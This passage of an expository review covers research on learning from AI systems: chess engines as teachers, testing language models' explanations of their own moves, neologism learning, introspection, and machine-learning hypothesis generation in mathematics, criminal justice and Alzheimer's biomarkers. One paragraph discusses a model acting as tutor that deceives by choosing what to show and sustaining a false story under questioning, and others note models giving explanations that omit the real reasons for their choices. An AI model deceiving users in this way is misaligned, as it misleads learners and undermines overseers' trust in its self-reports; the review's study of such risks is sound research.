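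In the coin-toss results, the adapted engine's benefit came from its partner's moves. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability compared with 1.16. But its partner's moves lost 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Part of this difference arose because the adapted engine set problems for the weak player on the other team. Hamade and colleagues separate out this effect and find that the adapted engine also helped its own partner more than Leela helped its partner.

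None of this is evidence of teaching, because Maia, the weak partner, learned nothing (its parameters stayed fixed) and no people took part. But teachers could use the standard that Hamade and colleagues propose, which is that a strong player's move is interpretable if a weaker player can continue effectively from it. Researchers could apply this standard to prototypes before showing them to anyone. If a model of a strong human player can't continue effectively after AlphaZero's move, the example may be a poor one to start with.

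### Putting the engine's plan into words

Researchers have also tried using language models to explain engine moves. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) extracts concepts from a chess model, picks the ones most relevant to a move and gives them to a language model to guide its commentary. It then uses another language model, guided by a chess model, to rate the commentary. Such ratings can show whether a comment is accurate and fluent, but an accurate, fluent comment may not make its reader a better player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes QUEEN, a language model that both chooses moves and explains them.

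Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, use a more demanding test. They judge a description by how well someone plays with it in hand. For each of 100 puzzles, they build a small tree containing the engine's best move in each position and up to three replies by the opponent. A language model turns the tree into a written plan. A player then follows the plan, and Stockfish evaluates the final position. They convert its evaluation into a winning probability:

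score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·cp))

Here cp is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn, so being one pawn ahead gives a score of about 0.59.

At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries up to three replies and continues from the one the player handles worst. A plan that works only against the expected reply therefore gets a low score. This would be a good addition to the grandmaster study, which asked for AlphaZero's move and did not test whether players could cope with other replies.

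In tests with language models as players, written plans improved play compared with no help, but usually less than the tree itself did. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting the tree into words loses some of the necessary detail. Descriptions based only on named concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped very little because they don't specify what to do next. This supports Schut and colleagues' choice to show concrete lines. Cui and colleagues report that written plans are promising for human players too, but warn against relying on language models as substitutes for people. Their players had the text in front of them, so the scores measure how useful the instructions were, not whether a player would remember them without the text.

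### Whether help improves unaided skill

A controlled chess experiment comes closer to testing what people can still do once the help is gone. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited online workers who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles on forks and pins, followed by five test puzzles. All participants saw the recommended move after a mistake in practice. One group got no explanation, another got empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous," and the third got useful ones, such as that a pawn move attacked the king and a rook at once.

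Shymanski and colleagues report that most explanations make people more satisfied, whatever their quality, so the grandmasters' comments that AlphaZero's ideas were "clever" and "very nice" are weak evidence of learning. The group given empty explanations is the most useful part of the experiment, because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving one. But the experiment taught familiar tactics to ordinary players, using explanations the researchers wrote themselves, and tested the players immediately after practice.

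Experiments outside chess have produced conflicting results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems, while 318 others worked alone. Everyone then tried three more problems without AI. The group that had lost access to GPT-5 did worse and gave up more easily. A pretest had excluded people who lacked the basic skills. The control group also had a sidebar, so the sudden change in the screen should not explain the difference.

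Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how much it cost to request AI help with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was unavailable. That comparison alone is weak evidence that asking for help caused the worse performance, since people who struggle may ask more. The researchers also used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change, and found that people who did more of their own reasoning tended to improve more. Performance with the AI also overpredicted performance without it.

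By contrast, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found a lasting benefit in an experiment on diagnosing cancer. People who had AI assistance for only the first 15 cases were right in 87.7 per cent of later cases, compared with 77.8 per cent for those who never had it. Another group received only highlighted nodules and an estimated probability of cancer, with no account of the relevant features. That group reached 82.4 per cent, so seeing examples labelled by the AI was enough to help.

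The results may differ because the assistance left people with different things to do. Someone working on fractions can copy an answer from a chatbot and learn nothing about the method. In the diagnosis experiment, each case linked an image to a judgement, the same association the person would need later. The grandmaster study resembles the diagnosis experiment, and it also made the players commit to an answer before they saw the solution. That is encouraging for its method, but none of the other experiments involved elite experts or knowledge that was new to people.

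### A stronger experiment

A better study could separate learning from priming while still teaching every player. With six concepts, for example, half of the players could study the first three and the other half the last three, and then everyone could take a test on all six. Priming should raise scores on every concept, while learning a concept should raise scores mainly on that one. Another group could spend the same time on random AlphaZero positions, which would show whether studying extracted concepts works better than ordinary study with an engine.

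The study would need many more answers. If half of the grandmasters' gain came from priming, the remaining rise would be from about 36 to 47 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a standard calculation gives about 310 answers in each condition. Forty players could supply them by attempting eight puzzles on concepts they had studied and eight on the others, although more players would be safer because answers from the same player are not fully independent. Forty of the world's best grandmasters are unlikely to volunteer, but researchers could recruit slightly weaker titled players and give them longer courses, though some concepts might be beyond them.

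Each puzzle should appear before the lessons for some players and after them for others, so that neither test is easier overall. Researchers should check every position with a strong engine other than AlphaZero and exclude those with several equally good moves. As in the test for the 3-3 invasion, some positions should look suitable for the concept when it doesn't apply, to identify players who have only learned to prefer strange moves.

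Players should also list the moves they are considering before choosing one. If the lessons make AlphaZero's move appear on more lists, they have helped players find the idea. If the move was already on the lists and players now choose it more often, the lessons have changed their preferences. Whoever marks the written reasoning should not know whether the player has studied that concept.

A second test with new positions, perhaps two months later, would show whether the learning lasts. The researchers should also have players continue some of the test positions against a fixed opponent of about grandmaster strength, and compare the results for concepts they had and hadn't studied. This would take many games because game results are noisy, but the results wouldn't depend on AlphaZero's evaluation of any move. They would also show whether players can use what they have learned, since a player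 could do well on the puzzle by provoking the pawn move and sacrificing the queen, but then handle the position badly and lose.

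## Asking a language model to explain what it knows

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles could not ask it why the bishop belonged on g5 or tell it which part of the plan they didn't understand. A language model can answer questions about its judgement, offer a second example when the first doesn't help, and skip what the learner already knows. But its explanation may be wrong even when its judgement is good.

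### A tutor that adapts to the learner

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using a language model as a cooperative teacher of its own concepts. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as probes, which examine the network from outside. Agentic interpretability has three components:

- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification or suggesting what to look at next.
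- Understanding builds up over a conversation with many turns.
- The model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, while the user gets better at anticipating the model.

Initiative matters because learners can't ask about an idea they don't know exists. Keeping track of the user can be as simple as rereading the conversation, where the user may have mentioned never having studied gravitational waves. It could also mean keeping an explicit record of what the user has and hasn't understood.

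In the paper's hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model would question a player in the style of Socrates and might find that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept, which the paper calls super_chess_37, through puzzles chosen to address that weakness, and the player could ask questions. Such a tutor could find out whether a grandmaster had missed the point of provoking the pawn or had just overlooked the queen sacrifice, and teach accordingly.

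The method is hard to evaluate because it adapts to each learner's replies, so no two people receive the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. That would save money, but a model may learn from an explanation that confuses a person, so the final test still needs people. They also suggest ending each conversation with a written summary, which others could check.

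They concede that their approach is a poor fit for models that may deceive, because a model acting as a tutor chooses what to show, and the learner can't easily notice what it leaves out. For high-stakes uses, they recommend inspective methods, or a combination in which researchers question the model while suppressing or amplifying parts of its network. They also argue that a deceptive model would find it hard to keep up a false story through long questioning. But a more capable model should find this easier. An honest model that understands its own workings poorly would also contradict itself, so a contradiction would not be good evidence of deception.

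### New words for a machine's concepts

If a model has a concept that people lack, there may be no word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should create new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. One reason is that familiar labels mislead. Researchers who found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative named it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the network's concept is the same as ours. A new label would remind readers that nobody has checked whether the two concepts match.

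People can also combine a new word with existing ones, for example to ask for an answer that is good by the model's standards but short. But the paper acknowledges that having a word for something doesn't mean understanding it, so somebody still has to find out what the word means.

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. In this method, researchers add one new word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when the new word isn't in the prompt.

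In one experiment, the researchers trained a new word to stand for what Gemma, Google's language model, treats as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma wrote effusively about tiramisu and scored its answers 3.8 on average. When they used it to ask for "extremely not good" answers, Gemma refused to provide a recipe and the average fell to 3.2.

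Gemma's own scores are a sensible measure here because the aim was to learn what Gemma prefers. But Gemma tends to give almost everything 4 out of 5, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary answers. The word may have done little to improve answers, and most of the difference may come from refusals. Even a word that captured Gemma's preferences perfectly would not show whether they are worth adopting.

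### Testing the model's own definition

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on a larger scale and asked the model to define its new words. They used seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. For each concept, a stronger language model wrote 2,100 answers to 700 questions, and each question ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Training chose the embedding **e** that minimised the average of

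L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is the question containing the new word, y⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the kind of answer the model would normally give. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻ and relative to its own probability before training.

The researchers then used the word in 100 new questions and measured how far the answers had moved from the model's normal behaviour towards the training examples:

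gap closed = (new score − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. If the new word brings the average down to 2 sentences, it closes 40.9 of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 98 per cent.

Next they asked Gemma what each new word meant. The training examples contained no definitions, so Gemma had to infer any correct definition from them. Gemma listed synonyms and answered 12 questions, and a stronger model condensed the answers into a written description. To test a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the gap again. They call this method plug-in evaluation.

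| Concept | New word | Written description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The written descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, which is impressive for a four-billion-parameter model. The main exception was the word for using "like" often. Gemma followed the pattern fully when given the word, but its description closed less than a third of the gap, so a model can evidently learn a simple habit without being able to describe it.

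A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description of wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, but it included, among other things, an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such a reply is wrong, but most wrong answers are coherent. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description is enough to produce the behaviour, but many different descriptions could be enough.

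The synonyms need even more caution, because some seem to be left over from the starting point. Each new embedding began as a copy of the one for either "accurate" or "single". When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for short answers, which had started as "accurate", its list included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the word about using "like", which had started as "single", the list included "solitary", "lone" and "single". Yet "precise" closed 48 per cent of the gap for short answers, perhaps because asking for precision discourages rambling. Testing a set of unrelated words in the same way would show how large an effect to expect by chance.

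One synonym for the one-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways that people would not expect. An AI tutor could likewise give a definition that works for other models but means nothing to its human student.

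People already understand all seven concepts, so a reader could spot a bad definition. The researchers also trained a word for something less familiar, answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, and 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt instead. This experiment measured only how well the word controlled Gemma. To learn something from the word, people would also need a definition that let them recognise a more probable answer themselves.

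### Whether a model knows its own reasons

The main objection to asking models for explanations is that they may have no access to the reasons for their behaviour. Kim and colleagues accept that current models often don't know why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, and compare them to native speakers who form correct sentences but struggle to explain the rules. Language models have also learned from vast amounts of human explanation, so they can give a plausible reason for almost any choice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically left out the factors that determined their decisions.

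Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, isn't enough to establish what the model knows. Dharna and colleagues point out that a network can perform computations that don't appear in its output, and they consider it an open question whether we can trust the written reasoning.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two things we might want from a model's description of itself. The description is faithful if it matches how the model behaves, and grounded if it comes from the process that produced the behaviour. Suppose a model recommends cheap flights and explains that it gives price the most weight. If it gives that explanation only because most travellers care about price, the explanation is faithful but not grounded. We could still use it to predict the model's recommendations. But if developers retrained the model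 to prefer short journeys, it might still give the same explanation.

The paper reports that faithful self-description can appear without any training for it. In one training run on a decision task, performance reached 0.92 by checkpoint 3,000 while faithfulness rose sharply to 0.83. But model size seems to matter, since among the Qwen3 models compared, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover the moderate faithfulness it had started with. So we can't assume that a model will get better at describing a task as it gets better at doing it.

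*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that models' self-descriptions can be grounded in their actual behaviour. It trained models to explain their own behaviour, using target explanations that stayed fixed while the behaviour drifted during training. The models' explanations matched the new behaviour better than the fixed targets did. Models that had only memorised the targets would have kept describing their old behaviour.

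A stricter test is whether a model can describe what happens inside its network better than an outside observer can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares models that explain their own internal representations with explanation methods derived from other models. If another model explains the network equally well, the self-description contains no inside information. Barez and colleagues also cover methods that use language models to describe activations in words, such as LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to do this. These methods produce only hypotheses about the activations, which researchers would have to test like any other description.

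### What chess explanations reveal

Chess is useful for testing explanations because we know every legal move and can measure how good each one is. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) used 200 endgame puzzles to study how much language models' explanations reveal about the moves they chose. An explanation that gives the real reason for a move should help a reader who knows the position work out which move the model chose.

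At first the explanations seemed very informative, mainly because they revealed the move. After Parfenova removed explicit hints about the move, they were only slightly more useful than the board alone, and the benefit depended on which model was trying to recover the move. When an explanation mentioned a familiar endgame theme, the move could be easier to guess, but it was not reliably more likely to be correct. An explanation can therefore sound right and fit the chosen move without showing much about why the model chose it or whether it was a good choice.

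QUEEN, the chess-playing language model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, is the closest thing so far to the tutor that Kim and colleagues imagine. Its developers connected a small language model to Leela Chess Zero's network, so the model can read Leela's activations as it writes. They first trained the connection on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces can give check. They then improved the explanations in rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after three candidate moves, another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result.

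Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. Its explanations improved less evenly. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations and gave QUEEN's 3.51 out of 5 for discussing the right alternatives, the same score it gave its own. But QUEEN's scored 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for Sol's and 3.30 for those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both models play chess much worse than QUEEN. Sol may favour its own style, but that wouldn't explain Gemini's lead over QUEEN.

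The training method makes this result unsurprising. The developers discarded a merged explanation if its line of play was illegal or if Stockfish rated it worse than the original. They had no similar check on the reasons given for the moves, so a false claim about a fork or a pin could survive as long as the moves were good, and QUEEN would learn from it. The developers acknowledge this limitation. Any field with a good measure of results but no measure of explanations is likely to have the same problem.

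It is also unclear whose knowledge QUEEN's explanations describe. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time. The developers take this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's move and make up an explanation afterwards, but QUEEN could still make up an explanation for a move it chose itself. Someone who wanted to know why Leela preferred a move would also often get QUEEN's reasons for a different one. Connecting a language model to AlphaZero would raise the same problem, because the explanations would come from the language model.

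### Checking an explanation against behaviour

Given these results, we should treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis about the model and test it on new cases. Suppose a strong chess-playing language model had faced the puzzle in which AlphaZero put its bishop on g5 to provoke a pawn move, and had chosen the same move.

We first ask the model for the principle behind the choice, stated generally enough to apply to other positions. An answer might be that it is worth provoking Black's h7 pawn to advance when the king is about to move behind it, because the advance weakens the king's shelter. We can't test an explanation in other positions if it only repeats the move and its likely continuation.

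Then we ask the model when the principle fails. It might answer that the bishop move no longer serves its purpose if the black king is heading for the other side of the board. Stating such exceptions makes the principle much easier to refute, because people can use a principle with no stated exceptions to justify almost any move.

Next we write down predictions for positions that the model hasn't yet seen. The principle should apply in some of these positions, and one of the exceptions in others. The rest should differ from the original position only in a detail that is irrelevant according to the explanation, such as a pawn on the far side of the board. A second group should predict the model's choices from the positions alone. If people with the explanation predict 70 of 100 choices correctly and people without it predict 68, the explanation barely helped.

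Finally, we see which move the model chooses in each position. We should start a new conversation for each position, because Parfenova found that a fluent explanation can influence which moves a model prefers. If the explanation is still in the conversation, the model might follow a principle that played no part in its original choice. We should also run each position several times, since language models can give different answers to the same question.

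If the model doesn't follow the principle in positions where it should apply, the explanation may be false or just incomplete. We can check whether the failures have something in common. Perhaps the model provokes the pawn only when it also has a queen near the king. We can then add that condition and test the revised principle on a new set of positions, because we could make any explanation fit the old ones by adding enough exceptions. If the failures have no pattern, we should discard the explanation.

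If the model still plays the bishop move in positions that its explanation lists as exceptions, something other than the stated reason probably drives the choice, perhaps a general tendency to put bishops on g5. If a seemingly irrelevant detail changes the choice, either the detail matters for a reason that the explanation left out, or the model's preference was never stable enough to need explaining.

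With access to the network, we can also check whether it represents the idea in the explanation. We could train a probe to detect that Black's king is about to move behind the pawn, then suppress that information and see whether the network becomes less likely to choose the bishop move. Making a change of the same size in a random direction would show how much any disturbance affects the choice. If only suppressing the king information has an effect, we have fairly good evidence that the explanation is grounded in what the network computes.

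Sometimes the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but suppressing the information doesn't change that behaviour. The explanation may then describe something that merely accompanies the real cause, in which case it could fail on unusual positions. The probe may also have found the wrong direction, or the network may store the information in several places, so this result alone isn't enough to reject the explanation.

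A probe may also find the idea in the network even though it doesn't affect the model's moves, as when Maia-2 represented a threat but predicted a move that failed to address it. The explanation is wrong about why the model chose its move, but the idea may still be worth learning. We could test the idea separately by having a strong engine play out positions with and without the bishop move.

That engine test is necessary even when the model's explanation matches its play, because a model can accurately describe its own mistake. If the model always provokes the pawn for the reason it gave, and loses more games as a result, its explanation is faithful but its advice is bad.

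## Science and medicine, where checks exist but are slow

An experiment or a later diagnosis can show whether a new idea about Alzheimer's disease is right, and a proof can do the same in mathematics, but these checks take much longer than the seconds an engine needs to grade a chess move. Researchers in such fields have used machine learning to generate hypotheses, and most follow the same procedure. They train a model to predict something better than experts or existing theory can, find out which information it relies on, state that as a hypothesis, and test the hypothesis without the model.

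Testing the hypothesis makes mistakes about the model less serious. Researchers may misunderstand what their model relies on and still arrive at a true hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is false, the test should reveal that whatever the model does.

Many projects never get beyond prediction. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a network that predicts patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians can. The network seems to detect physical defects that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the study could not isolate them, so doctors did not learn what to look for.

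### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds and used a neural network to look for it.

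The researchers computed invariants for about 2.7 million knots and trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent. A knot's signature is always even, so the smallest possible error is 2, and the network was never wrong by more than that.

The researchers then used attribution, which estimates how much each input matters to a network's predictions. For the i-th measurement they calculated

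rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's loss, xᵢ is the measurement, and the sum runs over N knots. A large rᵢ means that a small change in the measurement changes the loss a lot. Three numbers stood out: the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. All three describe the shape of the cusp, a region of the space surrounding the knot. A new network given only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

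The mathematicians still had to work out how the numbers fitted together. They combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Suppose λ is 16 and μ is 1 + i. Then λ/μ is 8 − 8i, and the slope is its real part, 8. The signature is roughly half the slope, so it should be about 4. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78 per cent of the time. Judging by accuracy alone, one short formula captured everything the network had learned from the geometry. None of the chess studies extracted a program's knowledge that completely.

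Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the signature σ could not stray too far from half the slope:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The researchers suspected that certain knots might break it, so they built about 36,000 knots by joining the ends of repetitive braids, and found counterexamples among them. They then brought in another geometric measurement that had ranked high in the attribution, the injectivity radius, and proved a revised version:

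|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

The full proof is in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021). The failed conjecture shows that a large test set can guarantee little. The early datasets contained ordinary and random knots, but someone had to construct the exceptions deliberately.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argues that deep learning contributed little to this theorem. Mathematicians chose the measurements, defined the slope, looked for exceptions and wrote the proof. The network showed only that a relation existed and that three inputs mattered. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, given a dozen inputs and millions of examples. He may well be right about how much credit the network deserves, but this doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

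Davis gives the network more credit for the paper's other result, which concerns pairs of elements in a symmetric group. Each pair has a graph and a polynomial. According to a conjecture that had been open for 40 years, the graph determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have 362,880 nodes, too many for anyone to spot patterns by eye. The researchers trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph and used attribution to find the parts of the graph that mattered most. Edges of one type appeared in those parts more often than expected, even though the input did not label edges by type.

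That observation suggested a way to split the graph into two parts. The mathematicians proved that one such split always gives the correct polynomial, and conjectured that every split of this kind does. They checked the conjecture on about three million graphs but did not prove it. After what happened with the knots, this check is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs large datasets and patterns that show up in cases people can calculate. A mathematician can build a large dataset by generating a million knots with known signatures, but a hospital can only collect data from the patients it has.

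### What judges respond to in a mug shot

Ludwig and Mullainathan applied the procedure to human decisions. In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers obtained records of 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges detained about 23 per cent of defendants. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

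The network's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.625. This means that, given one randomly chosen detained defendant and one randomly chosen released defendant, the network assigns the detained one a higher detention probability 62.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network's score is poor for image recognition, but judges are hard to predict. The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in decisions that the researchers could predict from all their data.

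This network predicts what judges do, including their mistakes, so people can learn only about judges from it and should not use it to learn whom to detain.

Before searching for new features, the researchers checked whether known ones could explain the network's predictions. Demographic features, skin colour and ratings of traits such as trustworthiness and attractiveness together accounted for 22.3 per cent of the variation in its output. The researchers also paid people to guess which of two defendants the judge had detained. These guesses were modestly accurate, but the network's predictions remained informative after the researchers adjusted for them, so the network was using something that people did not recognise, even tacitly.

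To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used a second model that generates realistic faces. They started with a face and gradually altered it to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. The altered versions differ mainly in the features that affect the prediction, whereas photographs of two real people differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the judge.

Participants saw pairs of these faces and guessed which one the network rated more likely to be detained, the same kind of test as predicting a Go program's moves. At first they were right just over half the time, but with feedback and payment for correct answers they reached nearly 70 per cent. When they then described the difference in their own words, more than 30 per cent named some version of "well-groomed", according to Bocconi University.

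Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to outsiders because researchers who interpret such images may project their own ideas onto them, as people do with inkblots. Another group of participants rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then produced new pairs of images that did not differ in grooming. This time participants described a wider or rounder face, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced".

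Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or had heavy faces. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the quarters with the heaviest and least heavy faces. By comparison, the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either feature was linked to judges' decisions.

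The researchers had also set aside 19,009 cases and left them untouched until the journal accepted the article. This guards against the common problem of researchers trying many analyses on the same test data and keeping the ones that work. The main findings held up on the untouched cases. But those cases came from the same county, so they can't show whether judges elsewhere respond to the same features.

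They also cannot show that a defendant's appearance causes the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that grooming and face shape were not simply proxies for substance abuse, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which people acting as judges saw criminal records paired with randomly altered faces. The participants detained defendants more often when the faces looked less groomed or less heavy. This evidence is suggestive, but the participants were not judges and their decisions sent nobody to jail. A better test of grooming would be to offer randomly chosen defendants a wash, a comb and clean clothes before the hearing, then compare judges' decisions about them with decisions about other defendants.

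The method can find only features that people can name, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say it cannot find entirely new concepts. Schut and colleagues could leave their chess concepts unnamed because players can show they have learned something by finding better moves, but a scientific hypothesis has to be clear enough for someone else to test.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on DNA sequences and on methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that help regulate genes. A second network combines Pleiades's activations for a person's DNA fragments to predict whether that person has Alzheimer's disease. Its data came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

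Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, investigated those predictions in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Using probes, it found that Pleiades's activations contained information about both methylation and the length of each fragment. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used attribution to find which of the autoencoder's features affected the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

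They then tried to reproduce the prediction without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the training data. A simple classifier used these 11 numbers to predict the disease in 25 people from a separate cohort. Goodfire built classifiers from methylation and from the estimated mix of cell types in the same way.

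| Measurements | AUC in the separate cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result for fragment length is better than chance, but the intervals overlap so much that we can't be confident it beats methylation. The sample is so small that, if about half of the 25 people had the disease, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08.

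A difference in fragment length could also come from how staff collected or processed the blood. The separate cohort makes this less likely, since a problem with handling at one clinic should not carry over to another, but patients and controls could differ for similar reasons in both places. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder rather than the disease. Its classifier scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, which Goodfire says suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's.

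So the only confirmation is the company's own test on 25 people, and Goodfire said validation in larger cohorts was under way. That is weak support for the claim on Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page that this was the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging this kind of research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. By this standard, the Alzheimer's work is precise but barely tested. The missing test is easy to describe, since anyone with suitable blood samples could calculate the same 11 numbers. Orgad and colleagues rate the AlphaZero study highly on both counts, which seems generous for an experiment with four grandmasters and no control group.

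The Alzheimer's case also shows that a useful discovery need not involve a new concept. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, and it is easy to understand. If the finding holds up, people will have learned from the model which familiar measurement to look at next.

### Hypotheses from collections of text

HypotheSAEs, a method that Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar procedure to text. Suppose a political scientist wants to know how the speeches of two parties differ. As Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, explain, the method first converts each speech into a list of numbers and uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite that list as features, most of them inactive. It then selects the features that best predict the party by minimising

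ℓ(y, Zβ) + λ‖β‖₁

Here y records the party behind each speech, Z contains the feature activations, and β gives each feature a weight. The first term, ℓ, penalises wrong predictions, and the second is a sparsity penalty like the one in a probe. Finally, a language model compares speeches that strongly activate a selected feature with speeches that don't activate it, and describes the difference in a sentence, which is used as the hypothesis.

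The same research group recommends in *Position* (2025) that researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, which probes can't do.

But a feature can predict the party for an uninteresting reason. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language about national parks predicted a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. Suppose each party gives 100 speeches, and both parties mention parks in 40 per cent of their speeches in states with a lot of public land and in 5 per cent elsewhere. If party A gives 80 of its speeches in the first group of states and party B gives 20, 33 per cent of A's speeches mention parks but only 12 per cent of B's. The parties seem to differ by 21 points, although they don't differ at all within each group of states.

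Xu and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting each group's average from each feature and from the outcome before selecting features. They also give small groups more weight so that large groups don't dominate. In a test on summaries of bills from the US Congress, they planted differences between two collections and checked which methods could recover them. When the relevant topics were rarest, their method reached an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for ordinary selection. The method fails if a difference points in opposite directions in different groups. Researchers then have to let each feature's weight vary by group.

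Experts also found the hypotheses from the adjusted methods more useful than those that only ordinary selection produced. But researchers have to say which groups to compare, so the adjustment can't remove a confounder that nobody has thought of.

### Signs that a hypothesis is wrong

Models often exploit artefacts, accidental properties of the data that happen to predict the answer. If every dog in a collection of photographs is outdoors and every cat is indoors, a network can tell them apart by the background. In a more realistic example, one of the hypotheses in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) about how different language models write concerns corrupted characters. The description may be accurate, but the corruption probably came from how someone saved the text, not from how a model writes.

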